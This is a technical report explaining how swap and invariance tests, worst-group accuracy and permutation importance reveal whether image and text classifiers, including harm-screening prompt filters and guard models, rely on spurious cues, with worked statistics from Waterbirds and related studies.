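# Detecting Shortcut Reliance in AI Classifiers with Invariance and Swap Tests

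## Why a classifier can score well for the wrong reason

Invariance tests and swap tests check whether a classifier relies on the content that determines the correct answer or on something that merely tends to accompany it. An invariance test changes a part of the input that should make no difference and requires the output to stay the same. A swap test is an invariance test that takes the replacement at random from another example. For photographs, the usual concern is that the classifier relies on the background. Text classifiers, including those that screen requests to AI systems, may also rely on features that merely accompany the correct answer.

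A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples that developers collect, rather than following a hand-written rule. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output agrees with most of the labels. Developers set some examples aside before training, then measure the proportion of these that the trained program labels correctly, to check that it has not simply memorised the training examples. This proportion is called the test accuracy, and most benchmarks report it.

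The held-out examples normally come from a random split of the same collection as the training examples. This gives a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on more data of the same kind, but it also means that accidental patterns in the collection appear in the test set. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, so will nearly all the cows in the test set, and a program that detects grass will appear to detect cows. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how accuracy then stays high throughout development and evaluation, and drops only when the classifier is given data in which the cue has changed or disappeared.

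In a photograph of a cow, the animal is the diagnostic content, the part that determines the correct label. The pasture is non-diagnostic content, because replacing it with a beach would not change the correct label. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between non-diagnostic content and a label. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails when the non-diagnostic content no longer accompanies the label. Inspecting a dataset can reveal a spurious correlation, but it cannot show whether a classifier trained on that dataset learned the shortcut.

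Sometimes a classifier relies on a cue that nobody would have thought to look for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess.

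### Clever Hans

Researchers often call this failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that he first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98 percent of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8 percent of 49 trials if nobody present did, so Hans was getting information from the questioner. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

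The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the horse's taps reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue at the wrong moment. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, the horse answered 14.

Classifiers can be tested the same way, by keeping the question the same, changing one thing that accompanies it, and seeing whether the answer changes. Pfungst also ran into a problem that can affect these tests. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72 percent of those trials right. Counting them as trials without the cue, as the horse's owner did, would suggest that Hans could answer without seeing anybody. Similarly, a classifier that depends on a cue can pass a test that only partly removes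 it.

### A worked case: Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation between bird type and background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5 percent on the other. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the number of images for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

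| Bird | Background | Training images | Answer of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | right on every image |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | wrong on every image |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | wrong on every image |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | right on every image |

A rule that answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95 percent. It would score 95 percent again on a held-out set with the same mixture. Always answering "landbird" would score only 77 percent, so the background rule would look impressive even though it uses no information about the bird. It is wrong on all 240 images in the two small groups.

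Average accuracy hides this because the two small groups make up only 5 percent of the data. Worst-group accuracy brings it out. To compute it, sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and non-diagnostic attribute (here, kind of bird and kind of background), work out the accuracy within each group, and take the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ examples in g)

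The background rule has an average accuracy of 95 percent but a worst-group accuracy of 0. A classifier that misclassified one in twenty examples in every group would have the same average, but its worst-group accuracy would also be 95 percent. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way had worst-group accuracies between these two.

Average accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, also depends on each group's share of the images. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets, because otherwise the rare groups would have had too few images to measure. Classifying by background alone gets 50 percent accuracy on a balanced set. But when they report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, which raises the score for the same rule on the same images to 95 percent.

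Worst-group accuracy also has limits. Somebody has to know which attribute to group by and label every test example with it. In an ordinary dataset, the smallest group may also be tiny. A random held-out set a fifth the size of the Waterbirds training set would contain about eleven waterbirds on land, so a single image would change that group's accuracy by nine points. A low worst-group accuracy also doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The 56 waterbirds on land might be hard to recognize, or the classifier might do poorly on waterbirds in general because it has had fewer of them to learn from. A swap test separates these explanations by showing the classifier the same bird on a different background.

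### Which rules survive which test

Geirhos and colleagues explain more generally what a test can and can't rule out by narrowing the set of all possible decision rules in stages. Most rules don't fit the training data. Of those that do, some fail on held-out data from the same source because they depend on peculiarities of the training examples. These are overfitting rules. Shortcuts pass this ordinary test but fail when conditions change systematically. Only the intended solution also works under the changed conditions.

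Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule a network learned. A simple three-layer network had learned position. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other places, its performance fell to random guessing.

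A test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the right conditions. A test set with randomised object sizes would expose the rule that counts white pixels, but not a rule based on position. Passing such a test therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't rely on what the test varied. Choosing what to vary also takes human judgement, because nothing in the training data marks shape as the correct basis for the answer. People bring that expectation, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Any test for shortcuts thus depends on a person first deciding which content is diagnostic, which is easy enough for birds and backgrounds but harder for text.

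### Why training settles on easy cues

When several rules fit the training data, training often arrives at the one that uses the background. This is partly because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, the usual training objective rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them, and provides little pressure to learn more once a simple predictor works. Training also tends towards simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with inputs that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough, or almost enough, to determine the label. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy using the digit alone, although a network trained only on the photographs got 95.4 percent. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out a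 weakness in this line of evidence, which came from partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a "feature" to apply to natural ones. They supply a rigorous definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

More recent theory tries to say when the easy cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, and a running cost D(p), the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its errors. With N training examples the total is L(p) + N × D(p). A background rule has a low fixed cost and a higher running cost, and for a rule that recognises birds it is the other way round. It follows that the bird rule becomes the cheaper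 one when N exceeds

(L(bird) − L) ÷ (D − D(bird)).

Based on the four Waterbirds counts, a perfect bird rule would save roughly 0.24 bits per image compared with the background rule, or about 1,170 bits over the whole training set. If recognising waterbirds takes over 1,170 bits more to describe than recognising water, the background rule gives the shorter total description. The size of that difference depends on the network, since one trained on millions of other photographs has already learned much of what it needs to recognise birds.

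The formula also suggests when more data will fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that it would, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Marty and colleagues argue that more data helps if it contains enough examples on which the easy cue fails, because those examples count against the background rule. Past a further point, more data can do harm, because it can favour a still more complicated rule that identifies which source an example came from and uses patterns specific to that source. In their experiments with coloured digits, the features that the networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts. Coloured digits are again an artificial case, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts the behaviour of any particular classifier.

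### Classifiers that read text

The same problem occurs in text. Sagawa and colleagues also used a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" to write contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples have a second sentence that contains such a word but follows from the first. These examples are the counterpart of the waterbirds on land. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar finding about BERT, a language model widely used at the time, which did better than chance at choosing the right line of argument by detecting the word "not".

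This report focuses mainly on text classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems for harm. A prompt filter reads a user's prompt and either blocks it or lets it through to a language model. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, and it may read the prompt, the response or both. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and outputs a score for a property such as harmfulness.

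For all of these, the diagnostic content is roughly what the person wants or what the response provides. Tone, length, spelling and format are mostly non-diagnostic. Suppose nearly all the harmful prompts in a training set were curt commands and nearly all the harmless ones were polite questions. A filter could reach high test accuracy by detecting curtness, just as the background rule does by detecting water. It would block a curt request for a soup recipe and allow a polite request for instructions to make a poison.

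## How content is exchanged between examples and the result scored

A swap test takes a trained classifier f and m held-out examples. Example i has diagnostic content dᵢ, such as a bird, and non-diagnostic content nᵢ, such as the background. The procedure is short:

1. Separate every example into dᵢ and nᵢ, and record its label yᵢ.
2. Draw a random permutation of the m examples. It gives each example i a donor, example j.
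3. Build the new example (dᵢ, nⱼ), which joins the bird from example i to the scene from its donor.
4. Label the new example yᵢ, since the bird is the same.
5. Run f on the new example and compare its answer with yᵢ, with its answer before the exchange, or with the donor's label yⱼ.
6. Repeat from step 2 with fresh permutations and average the results.

A permutation uses every donor exactly once, so the new set contains the same birds and scenes as the old one and differs only in how they are paired. If a test instead made every background grey, the classifier would receive images unlike any in its training data, and a drop in accuracy could come from either the unfamiliar grey or the missing cue.

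The split in step 1 is rarely clean. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine classes. To get backgrounds without objects, they covered each object with repeated strips of the surrounding scene. They avoided neural networks that fill gaps automatically, because one might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. But a classifier trained only on objects against black backgrounds still got about 23 percent of these object-free pictures right, compared with 11 percent by chance, apparently because the size of the covered area was a clue to the object's class.

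### Within-class and across-class exchange

The test measures different things depending on which donors step 2 allows. In a within-class exchange, the donor has the same label, so a waterbird gets another waterbird's background and the cue agrees with the label as often as before. An across-class exchange ignores the labels, so the background no longer predicts the bird. A harsher version takes every donor from a different class, which makes the cue wrong every time.

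It may seem natural to compare accuracy after an across-class exchange with accuracy on the untouched photographs. But a pasted bird has rough edges and perhaps a rim of its old background, and these can cause errors even in a classifier that ignores scenery. A within-class exchange involves the same cutting and pasting, so Xiao and colleagues use it as the control and subtract:

accuracy gap = accuracy after within-class exchange − accuracy after across-class exchange

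The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of control. One of their networks classified 97.6 percent of the untouched images correctly, 91.0 percent after within-class exchange and 78.0 percent after across-class exchange. Across-class exchange therefore lowers accuracy by 19.6 points relative to the untouched images, but 6.6 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. The accuracy gap is the remaining 13.0 points, the difference between the two kinds of exchange.

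The subtraction is exact only if cutting and pasting reduces accuracy equally in both sets. After an across-class exchange, a rim of old background around the bird still indicates the right label, which makes the gap too small. Pfungst's undersized blinders caused the same problem. A bird cut from a dark forest may also have a more conspicuous outline against a bright sea than against another forest, which would make the gap too large.

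### What the scores count

Four scores are in use. In the table, s is the number, such as a probability of harm, that a classifier computes before it assigns a label.

| Score | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | accuracy within class − accuracy across class | labels |
| Flip rate | number of examples with f(dᵢ, nⱼ) ≠ f(dᵢ, nᵢ), ÷ m | no labels, if donors come from the whole set |
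| Mean change in score | average of s(dᵢ, nⱼ) − s(dᵢ, nᵢ) | access to s |
| Follow rate | number of examples with f(dᵢ, nⱼ) = yⱼ, ÷ m | labels of the donors |

Gains and losses can cancel in the accuracy gap. Suppose that among 100 images, the classifier gets 12 right after the within-class exchange and wrong after the across-class one, while 9 go the other way. The gap is only 3 points, although 21 answers depended on the background. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, but it doesn't distinguish a new mistake from a corrected one. It also compares each answer with the one for the original example, so it includes flips caused by cutting and pasting unless the tester subtracts the flip rate of a within-class exchange.

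Both scores miss changes that don't cross a threshold. If a prompt filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, an exchange that moves a harmless prompt from 0.10 to 0.45 doesn't change the decision, though a slightly odder prompt with the same cue might be blocked. The mean change in score includes such shifts, but rises and falls cancel. If scores rise by 0.3 on half the prompts and fall by 0.3 on the other half, the mean change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes, or averaging separately for each direction of exchange, avoids this. A score that starts at 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so a small change there doesn't mean that the cue has little effect on the filter.

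The follow rate is the share of test pictures for which the classifier gives the answer that the imported cue suggests. Hidayat (2026) measured it in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using an artificial dataset of black handwritten digits pasted over small photographs. During training, each of the ten digits had its own set of photographs, so the photograph alone was enough to identify the digit. For the test, Hidayat reassigned the sets to other digits. With eight photographs per digit, a small network named the correct digit in 71.3 percent of the test pictures and the digit that the photograph had accompanied in training in 26.9 percent. Averaging the outputs of eight such networks raised accuracy to 88.4 percent and lowered the follow rate to 16.3 percent.

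Those last two figures add up to 104.7 percent. This is possible only if, in at least 4.7 percent of the pictures, the reassigned photograph still came from the digit's own set, so that a correct answer also counted as following the cue. Even a classifier that uses only the digit, and always classifies it correctly, would therefore have a follow rate above zero. With ten equally common classes and donors from the whole set, its follow rate would be 10 percent. The score also misses some reliance. Hidayat points out that a network can use the background without predicting the background's class, for instance if an unexpected scene leads it to predict a third class.

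Xiao and colleagues also score images individually. They count an image as requiring its background if the network labels the original correctly but mislabels the same object on a random background. About 35 percent of their test images met this criterion. The score has no within-class control, so the 35 percent includes images that the network got wrong because of rough edges. It also uses only one random background per object, and a different background would have changed the category of some images.

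### From an accuracy gap to a share of images

A simple model helps interpret the accuracy gap. Suppose that for a share q of the images, the classifier always names the class the background came from, regardless of the object. For all other images, it correctly names the object's class, regardless of the background. There are k classes, and the across-class exchange picks the class of each new background uniformly at random.

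After a within-class exchange, every answer is right. After an across-class exchange, the share 1 − q is still right, and images in the share q are right only when the new background happens to come from the correct class, which has probability 1/k. So

accuracy gap = 1 − [(1 − q) + q/k] = q(1 − 1/k).

With nine classes, a gap of 13 points gives q = 0.13 ÷ (8/9), or about 14.6 percent of the images. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the same gap would give 26 percent, because half of the random donors carry a cue that agrees with the label. Gaps therefore can't be compared directly between tasks with different numbers of classes.

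Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. Mistakes about the object don't matter as long as they are equally common after both exchanges, since they cancel. Mistakes in reading the background do matter. If answers based on the background alone have accuracy w after a within-class exchange and c after an across-class exchange, then

accuracy gap = q(w − c).

If the classifier recognises a background's class only 80 percent of the time, the 13-point gap corresponds to q = 0.13 ÷ (0.80 − 0.11), or about 19 percent, so 14.6 percent is an underestimate.

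Unequal classes change c. In the Waterbirds training set, 77 percent of the birds are landbirds and 74 percent of the backgrounds are land. After a random exchange, a rule that uses only the background is therefore right with probability 0.77 × 0.74 + 0.23 × 0.26, or about 63 percent. After an exchange within classes it is right 95 percent of the time, a gap of 32 points. The simple two-class formula would then put q at 64 percent, even though the rule relies on the background for every image. Testers can avoid this error by balancing the classes before the exchange.

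The assumption that either the background or the object decides the answer is harder to drop. Real networks combine evidence, and a background may change the answer only when the object is blurred or half hidden. In that case, q describes the average influence of backgrounds, and no identifiable set of images corresponds to it. The follow rate offers a partial check. Under the simple model it equals q + (1 − q)/k, so it exceeds the baseline 1/k by q(1 − 1/k), which is also the accuracy gap. If the gap is much larger than this excess, the new backgrounds are disrupting the classifier without making it predict their class.

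### Permutation importance and the switched loss

Statisticians were using the same operation on tables of numbers long before anyone exchanged image backgrounds. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. Each row of the table is an example and each column a feature, such as age or income. To measure the importance of a feature, shuffle its column and leave the rest of the table alone:

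importance = sum over i of [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with the feature shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this recipe into a quantity defined for a whole population. They draw two independent examples, a and b, and give the model the label and most of the features from b but the features under test from a. The expected result is the "switched" loss. With n for the features under test and d for the rest, it is

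e_switch(f) = E[ L(f, (y_b, n_a, d_b)) ],

where E stands for the average over all pairs of examples. They then define the model's reliance on n as the ratio e_switch ÷ e_orig, where e_orig is the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling n makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Ratios below 1 can occur if a model uses a feature the wrong way round, so that scrambling it helps.

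Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference e_switch − e_orig. With the zero-or-one loss, this is the original accuracy minus the accuracy after an across-class exchange. It has no within-class control, but tabular data doesn't need one because moving a number between rows creates no editing artifacts. For images, the difference or the accuracy gap is usually easier to interpret than the ratio, because a very accurate classifier can reach a high ratio through a few extra mistakes. Xiao and colleagues' network with the 13-point gap had an error rate of 2.4 percent on untouched images and 22.0 percent after across-class exchange, a ratio of about 9. Relative to its 9.0 percent error rate after within-class exchange, the ratio is 2.4.

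### How much the result would vary

A single permutation gives each object one new background, and another permutation would give a slightly different score. Fisher and colleagues remove this source of noise by using every possible pair:

estimate of e_switch = [1 ÷ m(m − 1)] × sum over all i ≠ j of L(f, (yᵢ, nⱼ, dᵢ))

Leaving out the pairs with i = j, which are the original examples, keeps the estimate unbiased. The number of classifier runs grows quickly, with 1,000 examples requiring 999,000. Splitting the examples into two halves and exchanging each with its counterpart in the other half takes only 1,000 runs. Repeating a random permutation ten or twenty times takes an intermediate number. Repetition reduces the noise from the choice of donors, but not the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 objects.

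Because the same objects appear in both exchanged sets, the uncertainty of an accuracy gap should come from paired differences. An object gets the value 1 if the classifier is right after the within-class exchange and wrong after the across-class exchange, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if the two results agree. The gap is the average of these values. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is their standard deviation divided by √m, where m is the number of objects. If 150 of 1,000 objects have the value 1 and 20 have the value −1, the gap is 13 points with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the two accuracies are 91 and 78 percent, treating them as coming from separate sets of objects would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

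This calculation assumes that the differences are independent, and they aren't if many objects share a donor. In a test with 1,000 objects and only 20 backgrounds, one peculiar background affects 50 results. A bootstrap accounts for this sharing by drawing objects and backgrounds separately in many random resamples of the data and recomputing the score on each. Fisher and colleagues show that the all-pairs estimate is a U-statistic, a well-studied type of estimate with its own error bounds, which apply provided the tester fixed the model beforehand.

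None of this covers variation between classifiers. Two networks with the same design and training data can rely on a cue to different degrees if they start from different random numbers. To account for this, Hidayat built five datasets, trained from four starting points on each, and resampled first the datasets and then the starting points. With eight photographs per digit, averaging eight networks improved accuracy by 17.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.4 to 26.8. Such a wide interval after twenty runs suggests that a swap test on one network is weak evidence about its training method.

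### Inputs unlike any in the training data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that random exchange creates combinations that never occur. In a table that records sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The model has no training data for such cases and has to extrapolate, so the importance score depends heavily on how it extrapolates.

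In one simulation, they generated an outcome from ten features, gave five of them equal weight, and made two of those five strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20 percent higher. Linear models kept the correct ranking because their straight-line fit stayed correct beyond the data. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on one feature, which was correlated with a second, irrelevant feature. The forest learned roughly the right pattern where it had data, but elsewhere its predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature. Shuffling moved many examples into regions without data, so the irrelevant feature appeared to matter.

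How much this damages a swap test depends on what the tester wants to know. Hooker and Mentch want a score that reflects how the outcome depends on the features, and for that purpose the forest's behaviour in the empty region is misleading. A swap test measures the classifier itself, and the forest's prediction does change there, which is a fault worth finding if such inputs will turn up in use. For example, a landbird over water is rare in the Waterbirds training set but ordinary on a coast. A wrong answer about a heron the size of a tree, however, has little bearing on real photographs.

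The within-class control involves the same pasting but mostly familiar pairings, while the across-class set has many unfamiliar ones, so the control doesn't settle the problem. The pattern of mistakes can help, because a classifier that relies on the background should predict the donor's class, while one that merely fails on strange inputs should spread its predictions over several classes. This check doesn't work with two classes, since only one wrong answer is possible.

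#### Exchanging only among similar examples

The usual reply to the objection is to restrict the exchange. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of the switched loss, in which a and b must agree on everything except the features under test:

e_cond(f) = E[ L(f, (y_b, n_a, d_b)) given that d_a = d_b ]

For a model that predicts promotion from age and wealth, a tester would exchange wealth only among people of the same age, to avoid unrealistic combinations such as a teenager with a retiree's savings. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so Fisher and colleagues also suggest predicting the tested feature from the others and exchanging only the residuals, which are the differences between its actual and predicted values.

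Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that exchanging residuals can still produce values outside the range of the data. They replace each value with the point at the same rank on a normal distribution, exchange residuals on that scale, and then convert back, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the old ones if the rescaled features are jointly normal. The method requires that the values in each feature column can be ordered. Backgrounds and writing styles have no such order, so it doesn't carry over directly to images or text.

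Every restricted exchange also has a drawback, because it varies the cue less. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to the variance that remains once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variance remains, and the score falls by about four fifths even though the model's weights are unchanged.

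Allowing only exchanges that produce plausible examples can keep a test from detecting a shortcut, and the stronger the spurious correlation, the less the test can detect. Suppose a tester exchanges Waterbirds backgrounds only among birds of the same class, so that every new picture is as plausible as the old ones. Waterbirds then receive water backgrounds 95 percent of the time, as before. A rule that reads only the background keeps its accuracy of 95 percent, and its flip rate is about 10 percent, compared with 38 percent after an unrestricted exchange. This restricted exchange is the within-class exchange, which serves as the control because it leaves the cue in agreement with the label.

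A better compromise, which Fisher and colleagues mention briefly, is to match examples on some properties and let others vary. For birds, a tester could match the object's size, position and lighting while letting the background switch between water and land. This excludes a heron the size of a tree and keeps a landbird over water, but the tester must judge which combinations are plausible.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing or shuffling the feature and training a new model, which avoids extrapolation completely. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. A network may use backgrounds even if it could have learned to classify well without them, so retraining can't replace a swap test on a classifier that is already trained.

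### Familiar and unfamiliar replacements

A tester can reshuffle backgrounds that the classifier saw in training or use new ones, and the results may differ considerably. Hidayat ran both versions on the digits. With four photographs per digit, eight networks got an average of 42.1 percent of the test pictures right when familiar photographs appeared with the wrong digits, and 67.6 percent when the photographs were new.

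A likely explanation is that the networks had learned to associate each familiar photograph with a digit, so pairing it with a different digit led them to a wrong answer. New photographs would have had no such association, so the networks could make more use of the digit itself. But new photographs also change the kind of picture the networks see, so any errors they cause may have nothing to do with a shortcut. Hidayat therefore bases conclusions about shortcut reliance mainly on the reshuffled photographs. The dataset is small and artificial, and a network can memorise four photographs per digit far more easily than it can memorise every lake.

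An exchange between ordinary test photographs falls in between. The classifier was not trained on that lake, but it was trained on others, and if it associates water with waterbirds, it will respond to this one. Replacing lakes with abstract patterns unrelated to any label would also break the link between background and label, but a classifier that does well on the patterns might still be misled by the next lake.

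### Checking the test with a planted shortcut

When a swap test finds no shortcut, the classifier may not rely on one, or the test may have missed it. To tell which, a tester can plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether the test detects it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents a careful version of this check for salience methods, which score each word in a text by its contribution to the classifier's answer. The same preparation of the training data works for a swap test.

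*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* added 20 percent more examples to existing datasets of film reviews and online comments. Each addition was a copy of an existing text with one or more invented tokens inserted, and the tokens alone determined its new label. In an example from a blog post with the same title (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), the label is negative if "zeroa" comes before "onea" and positive in the opposite order, whatever the review says. Some of the original reviews received just one of the tokens and kept their labels, so that the classifier couldn't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

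Bastings and colleagues then confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 percent, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance. So the tokens were sufficient and necessary for a good score on those texts. On the ordinary test sets, the classifiers trained on the mixed data did at most 0.6 points worse on average.

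Filippova and Ebert report that four salience methods differed widely in how many of the planted tokens they placed at the top of their rankings for a BERT classifier. One method found all of them, and the others found 78, 71 and 31 percent. All four methods are established, and without planted tokens there would have been little reason to prefer the one that found them all.

A swap test must likewise show a large gap for the classifier with the shortcut and a gap near zero for the one without. A test could fail this requirement if it moved the two tokens from a donor text into another text but inserted them at random positions. The tokens would end up in the wrong order half the time, so a classifier that relied completely on them would have an accuracy of about 50 percent after both the within-class and the across-class exchange, and the gap would be zero. Keeping the tokens in their original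 order would fix the test, but a tester who had never planted a shortcut might not discover the fault.

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use it. In Hidayat's data, the photograph always revealed the digit, yet a small network with 32 or more photographs per digit relied little on the photographs and classified over 91 percent of the reshuffled pictures correctly. With eight per digit, it scored 71.3 percent, while two larger networks scored 13.0 and 26.6 percent on the same task. If a tester had assumed that all of these networks had learned the shortcut, a correct test result for the small network would have looked like a failure of the test. Hidayat also trained the small network on digits without photographs, and it reached about 94 percent, so unreadable digits don't explain the low scores.

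A swap test should at least detect invented tokens that always determine the label, since most natural cues are weaker and mixed up with the content that matters. A tester can make the check harder by planting cues that agree with the label only 90 percent of the time, then 80, until the test no longer separates the two classifiers. If the classifiers with the weaker cues still rely on them, that point marks the weakest reliance the test can detect.

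## What it means for a classifier to be invariant

A swap test compares a classifier's answers to two versions of the same example. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the property that such a test looks for. Let Z be an attribute that should not influence the answer, such as the kind of background, and let z be one of its values, such as land. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had had the value z, with everything outside Z's influence unchanged. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

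f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. The equation has to hold for each example separately, and it applies to whatever f outputs. If f outputs a probability, any shift violates it, even one too small to change the decision.

Only one version of each example exists, so a tester has to construct the other, usually imperfectly. A gull swimming at sea would probably be standing if it were on land, and X(land) includes that change of posture because the place influences it. Pasting a field behind a swimming gull doesn't change its posture, so a swap test checks only part of what the definition covers.

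### How the attribute and the label are connected

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts. Z does not influence the unaffected part. Z influences the irrelevant part, which has no causal link to the label. The mixed part has causal links to both Z and the label. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the unaffected part.

In some tasks the text causes the label. Suppose a classifier predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Shoppers vote after reading the review, so the text influences the votes. The classifier is not invariant to sentiment if its prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!" The mixed part could be the amount of detail, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more informative review.

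In other tasks the label causes the text. A film critic's star rating reflects an opinion that the critic then explains in writing. If Z is the film's genre, replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant should not change the predicted rating.

An attribute can be associated with the label even when neither affects the other. The two may share a common cause. People who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also give more helpful votes, which would make cheerfulness correlate with helpfulness. The association can also come from how the data were selected. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in that dataset.

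The direction of causation between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that a writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text. Datasets for harm classifiers can contain both kinds of example. The label comes first when a developer asks somebody to write a harmful prompt, but the text comes first when an annotator judges a prompt from a real user.

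### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Nobody can observe both versions of an example, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which patterns an invariant classifier's predictions must show in an ordinary dataset. They call these patterns signatures.

| How the data arose | Signature of an invariant classifier |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z within each label |
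| The text causes the label, and a common cause but no selection connects Z with the label | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The text causes the label, selection but no common cause connects Z with the label, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z within each label |

An association is purely spurious if, once Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Fairness research uses the same two conditions when Z is an attribute such as sex or race. Independence overall is called demographic parity, and independence within each label is called equalized odds.

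On Waterbirds, a test that required a classifier's answers to be independent of the background overall would reject a perfect classifier. The label causes the input in this dataset, because the kind of bird determines what the picture shows. A perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" for 1,057 of the 1,241 training pictures with water (85 percent) but for 56 of the 3,554 with land (1.6 percent). Its answers would be strongly associated with the background, although the background has no influence on them. Among waterbirds alone, it would answer "waterbird" every time on either background.

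The opposite mistake is possible with helpful votes. Suppose half of all reviews are well written and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always cheerful, other reviews are always gloomy, and a review gets helpful votes if it is well written or about a book. A classifier that judges only the writing predicts "helpful" for half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment overall. But among reviews that got helpful votes, all the gloomy ones are well written and only half of the cheerful ones are. Requiring independence within each label would therefore reject this classifier, even though sentiment has no effect on it.

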